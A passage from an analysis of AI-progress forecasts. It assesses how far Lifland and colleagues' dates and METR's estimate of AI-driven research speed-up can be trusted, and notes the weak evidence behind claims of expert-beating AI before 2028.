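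These dates agree within about a year and a half, but most of them come from data about one company over a short period. The February date is also weaker because the group got it by discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's finding, which was more than 96% of them even in the most aggressive version. The remaining runs show what the surprise implies if the model is sound, but if the surprise happened because the model is wrong, they are only the runs whose errors happened to cancel out in November. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

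Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they wrote quickly and might have made modelling errors, and they called their analysis of why the model had failed "highly preliminary". They also suspected that staff overstate how much AI helps them. Still, they thought it very unlikely that any mistake would overturn their main conclusions.

METR's report, the largest single influence on the new forecasts, is the greater source of uncertainty. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it estimated the overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.2 to 2.6. The lower figure is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, so if it is correct, there was no surprise. Forecasts like the one Cotra calls naive are at the other end, with the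 acceleration compounding and superintelligence arriving within a year.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Of the forecasts, this one is closest to full human-level performance and has the least data behind it. The trends in the table all concern AI research, and none measures lasting memory or the ability to file an expense claim through a badly documented university portal. To get from automated AI research to expert-beating performance at virtually all tasks within months, the automated researchers would have to find and fix weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to measure.
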